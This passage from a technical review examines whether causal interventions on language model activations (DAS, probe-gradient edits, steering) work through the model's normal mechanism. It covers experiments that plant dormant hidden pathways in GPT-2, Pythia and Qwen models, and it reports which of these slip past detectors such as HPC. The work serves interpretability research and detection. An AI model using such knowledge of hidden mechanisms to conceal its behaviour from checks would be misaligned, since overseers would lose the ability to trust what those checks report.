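Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely in a real MLP because almost exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They concede that this argument assumes that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units, since one could otherwise choose axes that mix them.

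It is also unclear how often real models rely on such pathways during an intervention. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on individual units outside their normal range, though their check can miss unusual combinations of values that are individually normal.

### Interventions trained to have an effect

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why swapping part of a state can change the output more than swapping all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest would move the output in the opposite direction.

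Suppose the states for two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the output is h₁ + h₂. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because this leaves out a part that would have lowered the output by 0.21. If the output is h₂ alone, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping only the component along the direction halfway between the two axes changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this second kind of case.

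Methods that train a direction to maximize its effect tend to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 sites in six small language models where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect. DAS, trained in the usual way, produced a significant effect at 4,300 of them, though most of these effects were small. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state swap, most of the excess disappeared.

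They leave open whether such an effect is an illusion or evidence of hidden structure. Their comparison measures only how much of the effect the natural source state produces. It can also miss an illusion entirely, as in the toy network, where the disputed swap and the whole-state swap both give an output of 5.

Training a probe doesn't reward directions for changing the model's output. An error in the released code of *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, leaves ten tasks unaffected. On those ten, DAS exceeded the whole-state swap in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods, including swaps along the directions of linear probes, did so in 76 of 600. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own swaps on similar grounds, because it selects subspaces for near independence from each other rather than for their effect.

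This advantage carries over only partly to gradient-based interventions. A probe-gradient edit can move the state any distance, whereas a swap along one direction never moves it further than the natural difference between the two inputs. An experimenter who increases ε until the output changes is also choosing the edit for its effect on the output, even though the probe was not trained for that effect.

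## Testing downstream whether the model used its normal mechanism

In a toy network, we can see which units an edit activates and whether natural states ever use them. In a language model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through a hidden pathway, so we have no known cases to test a detector on. Liu and Chen created such cases by adding hidden pathways to real models. Switching those pathways off shows which interventions depended on them.

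### Pathways that ordinary prompts never activate

Liu and Chen used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, the model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In the gender task, it should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", not "she". Each intervention changes the model's internal state at the subject or the last token, and succeeds if the model then gives the answer for a paired prompt, such as the same sentence with "queen" in place of "king".

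A planted unit sits in the feedforward part (MLP) of a layer two or four layers after the intervention. It reads the MLP's input x at the last token and computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

where u is a direction of length 1. The threshold b is the highest value that u · x reaches on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose u · x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 4, and the margin is 0.5. The threshold is then 4.5, so the unit outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes u · x to 5.5 switches the unit on. For most pathways, an overshoot of this size shifts the log-odds between the two answers by about 3, which multiplies the odds by 20.

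Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half respond to directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half respond to directions in which natural inputs hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. There are four kinds of pathway, which differ in how the units affect the output:

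- Silent pathways write to the output through new units.
- Hijack pathways feed into one existing unit that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways feed into 64 existing units.
- In-range pathways feed into 128 existing units but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

The experiments covered 928 configurations (combinations of model, task, pathway, intervention site and random seed) and 1,405,500 interventions. The interventions included swaps of whole states, average differences multiplied by up to 5, and several versions of DAS, but no edits along a probe's gradient. A successful intervention counts as a wrong-mechanism success if the model's answer flips back when the pathways are turned off.

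### Why distance picked out the wrong interventions

Liu and Chen first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes lie farther from natural states than genuine ones. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a local plane through natural states did worse than chance (0.5), with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. On the agreement task, these two distances had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen and 0.47 to 0.62 in the two Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance did better in GPT-2, with 0.60 to 0.82, but was mostly below chance in Qwen.

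Edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism can stay closer to natural states than genuine successes, because the wrong pathway can change the answer with a smaller edit. Suppose the model's log-odds for "he" over "she" are 4. Moving the state in the direction that the model normally uses for gender lowers the log-odds by 2 per unit of length, so an edit has to be longer than 2 to produce "she". Moving it in a direction that activates a planted unit has no effect for the first half unit of length and then lowers the log-odds by 8 per unit, so an edit only has to be longer than 1. If both directions lead away from natural states equally fast, the wrong-mechanism successes begin at half the distance of the genuine ones. Liu and Chen consider this kind of explanation plausible but did not test it separately.

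Liu and Chen also included failed interventions and tested whether the same two distances could identify the interventions in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The distances did better on this test, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. Distance can therefore help find edits that activate a pathway, but it was of little use for deciding whether to trust an intervention that gave the expected answer, which is the decision experimenters usually face.

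### Clamping later units to their natural ranges

The detector that Liu and Chen propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention. It works in four steps:

1. For each answer, run the model on natural prompts that lead to it. Record the range of every later MLP unit at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent of values at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the model's answer.
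3. Run it again, but clamp every later unit to its range for that answer. If a unit stays between 0 and 2 in natural "she" runs and the intervention drives it to 5, the clamp sets it to 2. Later layers then receive the clamped values.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer has disappeared, and divide this by the typical preference in natural runs.

Suppose an intervention makes the model prefer "she" by 3, but with the clamps applied it prefers "he" by 1. The clamps have changed the preference by 4, so if the typical natural preference is also 4, HPC is 1. An edit that moves the state only in directions that don't affect later layers scores 0, however far it moves the state. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of harmful edits. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged at least 93 percent of these harmless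 edits, while HPC flagged none.

The table shows how well several detectors identified wrong-mechanism successes in the language models. Each range covers both tasks and all four models. The first column of results combines silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which all drive individual units outside their natural ranges.

| Detector | AUROC, pathways visible in single units | AUROC, in-range pathways |
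|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of adding the edit's unnatural part to natural states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusualness of later activity, without clamping | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection onto nearby natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

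The third detector is a test that Grant and colleagues proposed for recognizing harmful departures from natural states. The fourth measures how far later activity is from natural activity but not whether the answer depends on the difference. HPC did better than both when single units left their ranges. This is expected for silent pathways, because clamping a unit that is always 0 on natural prompts effectively switches the pathway off. The results for hijack and distributed pathways are more informative, because those pathways use units that are also active on natural prompts.

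HPC depends on how much of the preference disappears, while the label depends on whether the answer flips. Suppose an intervention makes the model prefer "she" by 10 with the pathways on and by 1 with them off. The answer is still "she" with the pathways off, so the intervention is labeled a genuine success and a high HPC score counts as a false alarm, even though the pathways supply nine tenths of the preference. This may be one reason why HPC did better at finding all interventions in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin when the pathways were visible in single units, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. For in-range pathways, the AUROCs on this task were only 0.59 to 0.80.

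The results are also somewhat less stable than the averages suggest. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all GPT-2 gender configurations, HPC's AUROC for pathways visible in single units was 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 when they averaged over configurations. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

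### When only the combination is unnatural

HPC was much less reliable for in-range pathways. Its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender.

Clamping each later unit to its natural range can leave an unnatural combination of values unchanged. Suppose two later units always have the values (1, 0) or (0, 1) in natural runs, and an edit produces (1, 1). Both units are within their ranges, so clamping changes nothing, even if a layer after them responds strongly when both are active.

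Liu and Chen therefore tried projecting the later activity onto a plane through the most similar natural activity before clamping it. In the two-unit network, this would move (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), the closest point on the line through the natural values. Projection raised the AUROC for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. The AUROC reached only 0.57 on gender in GPT-2 and 0.48 on gender in Qwen, where no detector was reliably better than chance. Projection can also create new unnatural activity, since no natural run in the two-unit network produces (0.5, 0.5) either.

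### Interventions that find the planted pathways

DAS trains its directions on the model's output, so it can find a hidden pathway that produces the intended answer more easily. Liu and Chen compared DAS directions trained with these pathways in place to directions trained on the original model. They then applied the directions from the original model with the pathways in place, multiplying the swapped difference by a random factor between 0.2 and 4.

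The table shows the share of successful interventions in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin. The ranges cover silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model | Gender, trained with pathways | Gender, trained without | Agreement, trained with pathways | Agreement, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 56–77% | 0.2–7% | 2–3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 39–53% | 17–26% | 2–3% |
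| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 47–63% | 46–47% | 13–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 31–60% | 47–76% | 4–13% |

When DAS was trained with these pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the gender task relied mainly on them. The shares were lower on agreement, where Liu and Chen describe the model's own signal as strong. They were also lower for in-range pathways, at 6 to 25 percent on gender. These figures depend on how strong and accessible the planted pathways are, so they do not estimate how often DAS finds hidden pathways in ordinary models.

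DAS trained without the pathways is the better comparison for a gradient-based intervention, because a probe's training does not reward changes in the model's output either. When this version of DAS succeeded on the gender task, it still often relied on the pathways. The direction it learned could not have adapted to them, so the likely cause is that the edit moved the state too far. A gradient edit with a large ε could also activate the pathways this way, but it might do so more or less often because a probe's gradient points in a different direction.

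Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the original DAS direction or the 32 directions in which the states at the site varied most. On the gender task in GPT-2, this version still succeeded in 12 to 26 percent of cases with pathways visible in single units, and every success relied mainly on those pathways. In the Pythia models, it succeeded in 16 to 24 percent of agreement cases, but only 20 to 51 percent of those successes relied mainly on the pathways. The models' own agreement signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

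### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if HPC exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. At most 0.8 percent of successes were suspicious in any model or task for whole-state swaps, average differences and ordinary DAS.

Restricted DAS was a harder test because it had to find an unusual way to change the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, it succeeded in 24 to 33 percent of cases, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. Liu and Chen take this as a sign that the model spreads its signal over many directions, which fits the position of Wu and colleagues. In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found that a DAS direction within any single attention head of layer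 8 never produced the intended name, while one in the layer's combined attention output did in about 48 percent of cases.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes were suspicious with the most variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with the top four excluded, or about 30 percent each time. On gender, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. The interventions had pushed normally active units outside their usual ranges and moved the state 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local plane of natural states as whole-state swaps at the same site. All of the suspicious cases occurred at one site, the last token at layer 20, so each count comes from at most three configurations with different random seeds. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, nobody can check whether the model used an abnormal mechanism. Later layers can also react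 to the clamps themselves, so HPC is an imperfect measure of what the answer depended on.

As a positive control, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, using edits known to have succeeded through the wrong mechanism. It caught 80 to 94 percent of these edits when single units left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when the pathway kept units in range. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against reliance on units outside their normal ranges, but almost no evidence about reliance on unnatural combinations of normal values.

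### Pathways that run through attention

HPC clamps only MLP units at the last token, so it can also miss effects that run through attention, which the model uses to read information from other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such effects in unmodified models. In a small Qwen model reading a movie review that contained "I cherished it", they replaced the whole layer 10 state for "cherished" with the one from a review of the opposite sentiment. This had about a tenth of the effect of replacing the entire input. Swapping only a DAS direction in that state had 86 percent of the effect of replacing the input, but only 9 percent when they held the attention weights at their values from the unedited run.

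Holding the attention weights fixed removed 75 percent of the total DAS effect at the 4,300 sites where DAS had an effect but whole-state swaps did not. Across all the sites examined, whole-state swaps kept 90 percent of their total effect with the weights fixed. A trained swap can thus make the model attend to a token that it would otherwise mostly ignore. An experimenter who uses only HPC might not notice this, though it need not be a hidden pathway in the strict sense.

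### Checking whether later computation uses the edited value

If the rule for the next step is known, an experimenter can test whether the model applies it to the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a system with eight states. The model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. Shih and colleagues edited the model's internal representation at the token for this bit to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

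The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80 percent of cases under one version of the rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits. When the experimenters changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that merely pushed the model toward one answer would not have this effect.

Shih and colleagues also studied a common form of steering, which adds a vector computed from average attention outputs. They chose one task in Qwen and one in Llama where it worked well. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the model's states on a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. They compared steering with replacing the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. Steering had 54 percent of the effect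 of this replacement in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, steering had less than 2 percent of the effect in both models, but so did inserting the natural state at the chosen layer alone. The steering vectors therefore did not work by recreating the natural state at that layer.

These experiments used average differences and steering vectors, not probe gradients, but both checks could also be applied to a gradient edit. In the sentence about the boy and the keys, an edit that makes the subject plural should favor "have" over "has" as well as "open" over "opens", and should leave "could" roughly as likely as before. The experimenter can also compare the edit's length with the distance between the natural states for "boy" and "boys".

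### Running the test on a probe-gradient edit

An experimenter can apply HPC to a gradient edit only if the model has layers after the edited one, because HPC clamps MLP units in those later layers. This rules out the final-layer edits of Davies, Jiang and Zhai, but the edits Canby and colleagues made in BERT's earlier layers would be suitable.

The natural ranges should come from sentences for which BERT itself gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one, excluding the test sentences. Liu and Chen estimated the ranges from the same prompts they used for the interventions, which makes the test less strict. The experimenter should also clamp units at tokens other than [MASK], because every token in BERT can attend to the edited [MASK] state and pass its effects back. Liu and Chen tested left-to-right models, in which an edit at the last token cannot affect earlier ones.

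The experimenter would then edit each sentence toward "plural" at several values of ε and run it with and without the clamps. As a check, the experimenter would also clamp the unedited "boys" sentence, which should hardly change the verb. If the verb changes substantially, the ranges are too narrow. Holding the attention weights at their values from the "boys" run would also help detect changes that occur through attention.

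Experimenters could plant pathways in the model to measure how often gradient edits rely on them. The pathways sit after the edited layer and are inactive on natural sentences, so training the probe with or without them would produce the same probe. If an edit stopped working when the pathways were switched off, its success would be due to where the probe's gradient leads, not to training that rewarded their use. Plotting the share of such successes against the edit size ε would show how large an edit must be before it starts to produce the right verb through the wrong mechanism.

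The edits of Khorasani and colleagues, which follow the gradient of the model's own output, need the same test. A planted unit that is off contributes nothing to this gradient, so it cannot influence the direction of an edit's first step. But if a step happens to switch the unit on, the gradient will include its effect, and later steps can use it.

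## Keeping edited states close to natural ones

Tests such as HPC can detect a bad edit only after the experimenter has made it. Other methods are designed to keep the edited state near natural ones from the start, and they range from a limit on the edit's length to a neural network trained on a billion natural states. Researchers developed most of these methods for DAS or steering vectors, so the evidence about probe-gradient edits is largely indirect.

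### Limiting the size of the edit

The least demanding remedy is the cap ε on how far each coordinate can move, which requires no data beyond what the probe needed. Davies and colleagues point out that the cap also lets experimenters trade completeness against selectivity, which most other causal probing methods don't allow.

However, a limit on length doesn't steer the edit toward natural states. In the two-dimensional example, the shortest probe edit was a fifth as long as the natural difference between singular and plural states, so any limit that allows the natural change also allows the misleading edit.

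### Scaling the step by the covariance of natural states

A better limit counts the edit's length in standard deviations of natural states. If Σ is their covariance matrix, an edit e has the Mahalanobis length √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e). Among all edits whose length by this measure is ρ, the one that lowers the probe's loss most, to a first approximation, is

e = −ρ Σ∇L / √(∇LᵀΣ∇L)

In practice, the experimenter multiplies the gradient by Σ before each step, which shrinks movement in directions in which natural states hardly vary.

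For a linear probe, this turns the gradient back into the difference between the class means, δ. The gradient of the loss for the target "plural" is −cw, where w = Σ⁻¹δ are the optimal probe's weights and c is a positive number that depends on the state. The scaled step therefore points along

−Σ∇L = cΣw = cΣΣ⁻¹δ = cδ

In the two-dimensional example, the singular mean now moves to the plural mean, (2, 0.2). A singular state at (1, −0.1) moves to (3, 0.1), so it stays one standard deviation above its class mean on the main axis and one below it on the thin axis. Σ is the covariance within each class, but the covariance of all the states together gives the same direction.

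Scaling also removes movement in directions where the sampled states never vary. In the toy network, whose states have the form (x, 0, x), multiplying any of the four probes' gradients by the covariance matrix gives the direction (1, 0, 1). All four edits then reach (5, 0, 5), the natural state for an input of 5.

The method requires a sample of natural states but no inverse of Σ, so it works even with fewer samples than dimensions. If the probe is regularized, scaling recovers the mean difference only approximately. With the probe trained on moderate noise (standard deviation 0.32), the ordinary edit ended 9.0 standard units from the plural mean. Scaling the gradient reduced this distance to 1.8.

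This remedy makes a linear probe almost unnecessary, since the experimenter could add the mean difference directly. The edit would then have the problems of mean-difference patching, which moved states away from natural ones in tests by Grant and colleagues and activated a hidden pathway in their small network. With a nonlinear probe, the scaled gradient can still differ from state to state. But a single covariance matrix describes an ellipsoid, so if natural states lie along a curve, the scaled edit may still move states away from them.

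### Penalizing unwanted changes

The experimenter can also add a term to the attack's loss for each property that should stay the same:

L(g(h'), z') + λ Σₖ D(gₖ(h'), gₖ(h))

In this formula, Σₖ is an ordinary sum, gₖ is a probe for the k-th non-target property, D measures how much its output changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Davies and colleagues proposed such a penalty but didn't test it. They also suggested using interval bound propagation to confine the edit to a region where the non-target probes' predictions can't change. This technique calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The closest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, where Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from penalizing changes to other squares.

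The penalty depends on good non-target probes. In the small example with two nouns, a probe that added both coordinates moved the state (−3, 1) to (−1, 3), which made "keys" more strongly plural and left "boy" singular. A strong penalty based on the second coordinate would move it to (1, 1) instead, a natural state with a plural subject. But if the probe for "keys" also adds the two coordinates, the penalty opposes the intended edit. The non-target probes therefore need training data in which the two properties are independent. They also can't serve as validation probes, because the edit was optimized against them.

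In *Plug and Play Language Models*, an early example of gradient editing, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a version of GPT-2 toward a topic or sentiment. They edited the stored keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. Before each new token, they took 3 to 10 steps along the gradient of a small classifier's score or of the probability of words from a topic list. They warned that, without a check, this quickly leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they used a penalty on the model's output.

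They added two safeguards. One was a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the edit, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The other was to choose the next word from a mixture of the two distributions, proportional to

p_edited^γ · p_original^(1−γ)

with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. Both safeguards suit text generation better than causal probing. A penalty on changes in word probabilities works against the switch from "opens" to "open" that the experiment is meant to measure. Mixing the distributions changes the output without making the internal state any more natural.

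### Training toward natural examples

If natural states with the intended values exist, the experimenter can pull the edited state toward them. Grant and colleagues average several such states into a target, h_CL, which they call a counterfactual latent vector. For the sentence about the boy and the keys, this could be the average [MASK] state from sentences in which both nouns are plural. Their counterfactual latent loss is

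L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ (h' · h_CL)/(‖h'‖ ‖h_CL‖)

The first part of the loss is half the squared distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Grant and colleagues multiplied this loss by a weight and added it to the usual Boundless DAS loss in a 7-billion-parameter model. With small weights, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states fell, and the swaps succeeded at least about as often as before. The dataset contained few states with exactly the required values, so they had to generate more inputs.

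In the small artificial network, they trained the swaps on this loss alone, comparing only the parts of the states that carry each variable, and the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 without a loss of accuracy. They also tested whether the learned swaps transfer to unfamiliar classes by training on four closely spaced classes and testing on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Swaps trained on the counterfactual latent loss transferred better than those trained with ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in distance was associated with a success rate about 3.4 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar classes. The runs used three different training losses, so this correlation may partly reflect other differences between them.

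For a probe-gradient edit, the experimenter could add L_CL to the probe's loss. But L_CL uses Euclidean distance, which can rank states badly. The table gives L_CL for states in the two-dimensional example, with the plural mean as the target and lower values being better.

| Edited state | Mahalanobis distance from plural mean | L_CL |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2), the plural mean | 0 | −0.50 |
| (3, 0.2), an ordinary plural state | 1.0 | 0.00 |
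| (2, 0.8), too far along the thin axis | 6.0 | −0.30 |
| (0.04, 0.40), the shortest probe edit | 2.8 | 1.84 |

The loss correctly rules out the shortest probe edit, but it is lower for a state six standard deviations from the mean than for an ordinary plural state. Replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the squared Mahalanobis distance would fix this.

Averaging natural states can also produce a bad target. In Grant and colleagues' hidden-pathway example, the network didn't classify the midpoint between the two class-A states as A. If the weight on L_CL is very large, the edit copies the target and the probe contributes nothing. Building the target also requires natural examples with the intended combination of values, so the experimenter gives up a main advantage of gradient-based interventions, which is that they can work without such examples.

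### A diffusion model of internal states

A more general approach is to train a network on natural states and use it to correct edited ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They collected one billion internal states from the middle layer of each of two Llama models, with about 1 and 8 billion parameters, as the models read web text. They then mixed each state z with random noise n,

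z_t = (1 − t)z + tn

and trained the diffusion model to predict n − z from the mixture. Following these predictions in small steps from t = 1 to t = 0 turns pure noise into an artificial state that resembles a natural one.

To correct an edited state, Luo and colleagues start from a mixture instead of pure noise:

1. Rescale each coordinate of the edited state by the mean and standard deviation of natural states.
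2. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the state back into the language model.

A larger t gives the diffusion model more freedom to correct the state but preserves less of the edit. The effect is easy to calculate if natural states follow a normal distribution and the diffusion model is perfect. Suppose that, after rescaling, natural states have a standard deviation of s in some direction. At t = 0.5, a deviation d from the mean in that direction becomes

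(s/√(s² + 1)) · (d + n)

where n is random with a standard deviation of 1. If s is 3, about 95 percent of the deviation survives. If s is 0.1, only about 10 percent survives, so an overshoot of 0.6 shrinks to 0.06. This is the kind of error that probe gradients tend to produce. But an intended change of 0.2 in the same direction shrinks to 0.02, while the noise adds a random change of about 0.1.

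Real states have more structure than a normal distribution, and the diffusion model can use that structure to recover more of the original state. When Luo and colleagues passed unedited states from the larger Llama model through the same procedure, the model's loss on text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The procedure could still damage a single property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, without raising the average loss much.

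The artificial states were close to natural ones but still distinguishable. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of states. For the larger Llama model, the distance was 5.93 between artificial and natural states, compared with 2.60 between two sets of natural states. This measure misses other kinds of differences, so the artificial states that Finlayson and colleagues built with the mean and covariance of natural ones would have a distance near zero.

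Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector. A language model rated how strongly each text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. Stronger steering usually raises the concept rating and lowers the fluency rating. With the correction, the texts expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The table gives the steering strengths that Luo and colleagues chose for comparing Llama 8B texts of equal or similar fluency.

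| Steering target | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency without and with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 out of 100 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |

In the last two rows, a strength of 1 means the steering vector is as long as an average state. At these settings, ordinary sentiment steering made the model repeat "I was a very good student", while the corrected version continued with a sentence about a story. The fluency ratings are low even with the correction, so in these examples it only reduces the damage to the text.

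The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average state. An FGSM edit at ε = 0.1 is much shorter than that, so correcting it may do more harm than good. Luo and colleagues also didn't use a separate probe to check whether the corrected state kept its other properties.

Training took up to 5.6 days on one data-center GPU. Better diffusion models gave better steering, but halving the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum takes about 60 times as much computation. The diffusion model also treats each token's state separately and receives no information about the original state or the intended value. Luo and colleagues suggest giving it the original state as an input, which could help it preserve properties that the edit should not change.

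### Following a curve instead of a straight line

When a property has many ordered values, the experimenter can fit a curve through natural states and move the edited state along it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* did this with questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" It averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 states for each answer, reduced to 64 principal components, and connected the averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The states for the seven days formed a loop.

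A straight line cuts across such a loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 22 percent of the radius from the center, where no day is much closer than another. In the experiment, straight-line steering made the model's probability jump between days that are not neighbors. Steering along the curve shifted the probability gradually from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

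The paper also fitted a curve to the output probabilities the model produces without intervention, then added up how far the steered outputs were from it. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The scores were 2.8 times lower on average with the curve. In another task, the model learned from its prompt that arbitrary words were arranged on a 5-by-5 grid. Moving along one dimension of a fitted surface changed the row but hardly changed the column, which suggests that this kind of edit can be selective.

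An experiment in the opposite direction, closer to a gradient-based intervention, used gradient descent within 32 principal components to search for internal states that would produce a series of natural output distributions. The states it found followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did, explaining 77 percent of the variation for days of the week compared with 42 percent. A gradient search can therefore end near natural states if it can't move in low-variance directions and its target is the full natural output distribution, which is a much stronger constraint than a probe's label.

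Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a probe's direction itself. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's internal states formed a curve. They then tried to shift the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500 without changing the spread.

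Moving halfway along the straight line between the average states for 300 and 700 made the predictions far too spread out. Moving along a fitted spline kept their standard deviation much closer to 100. Checking only the mean could miss this difference. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 has the desired mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes for nine means between 300 and 700 and moved the state along the difference between the weights of the 700 and 300 probes. This direction is the gradient of the difference between the two probes' scores, so moving along it amounts to a simple probe-gradient edit. This edit too led to predictions unlike the intended distributions, even though the probes were 87 to 99 percent accurate, depending on the layer. Combining the probes for intermediate means into a changing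 direction worked better, but it kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

Both papers rely on properties with a known order. Grammatical number in English, by contrast, has only two values, and no natural sentence has a subject between singular and plural. For such a property, finding a suitable endpoint matters more than the path. *Manifold Steering* also leaves open whether the method works for abstract concepts such as persuasion, whose structure is harder to see in the output.

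### Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers

Apart from the output penalty, the remedies so far apply only to the edited state. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. For each later MLP, they fitted the main directions of natural activity in runs that gave the intended answer. They measured how far the activity after an intervention lay from these directions, relative to the size of that activity, and averaged this over the layers. They trained DAS to minimize its usual loss plus five times this average.

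The tests of the penalty used only GPT-2, with an intervention at layer 2 and planted pathways at layer 4. Each cell in the table shows how often the intervention succeeded on the gender task and, in parentheses, the share of those successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways.

| Pathway | DAS | DAS with penalty | Restricted DAS | Restricted DAS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98% (98.5%) | 87% (4.5%) | 52.5% (100%) | 41% (100%) |
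| Hijack | 94% (100%) | 88% (4.7%) | 66% (100%) | 17% (100%) |
| Distributed | 96% (100%) | 89% (4.5%) | 34.5% (100%) | 30% (92.3%) |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty almost eliminated reliance on the planted pathways and lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points. For restricted DAS, which can't use the main directions at the site, the penalty made successes rarer, but nearly all the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty apparently redirects a search to the model's normal mechanism only if the search can reach that mechanism. The experiment provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because ordinary DAS didn't rely on them in these runs even without the penalty.

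An experimenter could add the same penalty to a probe-gradient edit, but would have to run the later layers and compute their gradients at every step. The result for restricted DAS suggests that the penalty may not be enough if the probe reads features that the model doesn't use, because the probe's gradient may then miss the model's normal mechanism. Like HPC, the penalty can't be applied to edits of BERT's final layer.

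### Risks of correcting an edit

Moving an edited state closer to natural ones can undo the edit. If a singular state has been edited only slightly toward plural, the nearest natural state is often another singular state, perhaps the original one. If the verb then stays singular, the experimenter might conclude that the model doesn't use number, although the corrected state still encodes a singular subject. The experimenter therefore has to measure completeness (how fully the edit changed the encoded number) again after the correction.

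A correction can also change other properties that usually occur together with the target. The grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated in ordinary text, so moving a state toward typical plural subjects can also make "keys" more plural. A mean difference computed from such text has the same problem. Matching the natural examples on the second noun avoids it, but a diffusion model trained on ordinary text learns the correlation.

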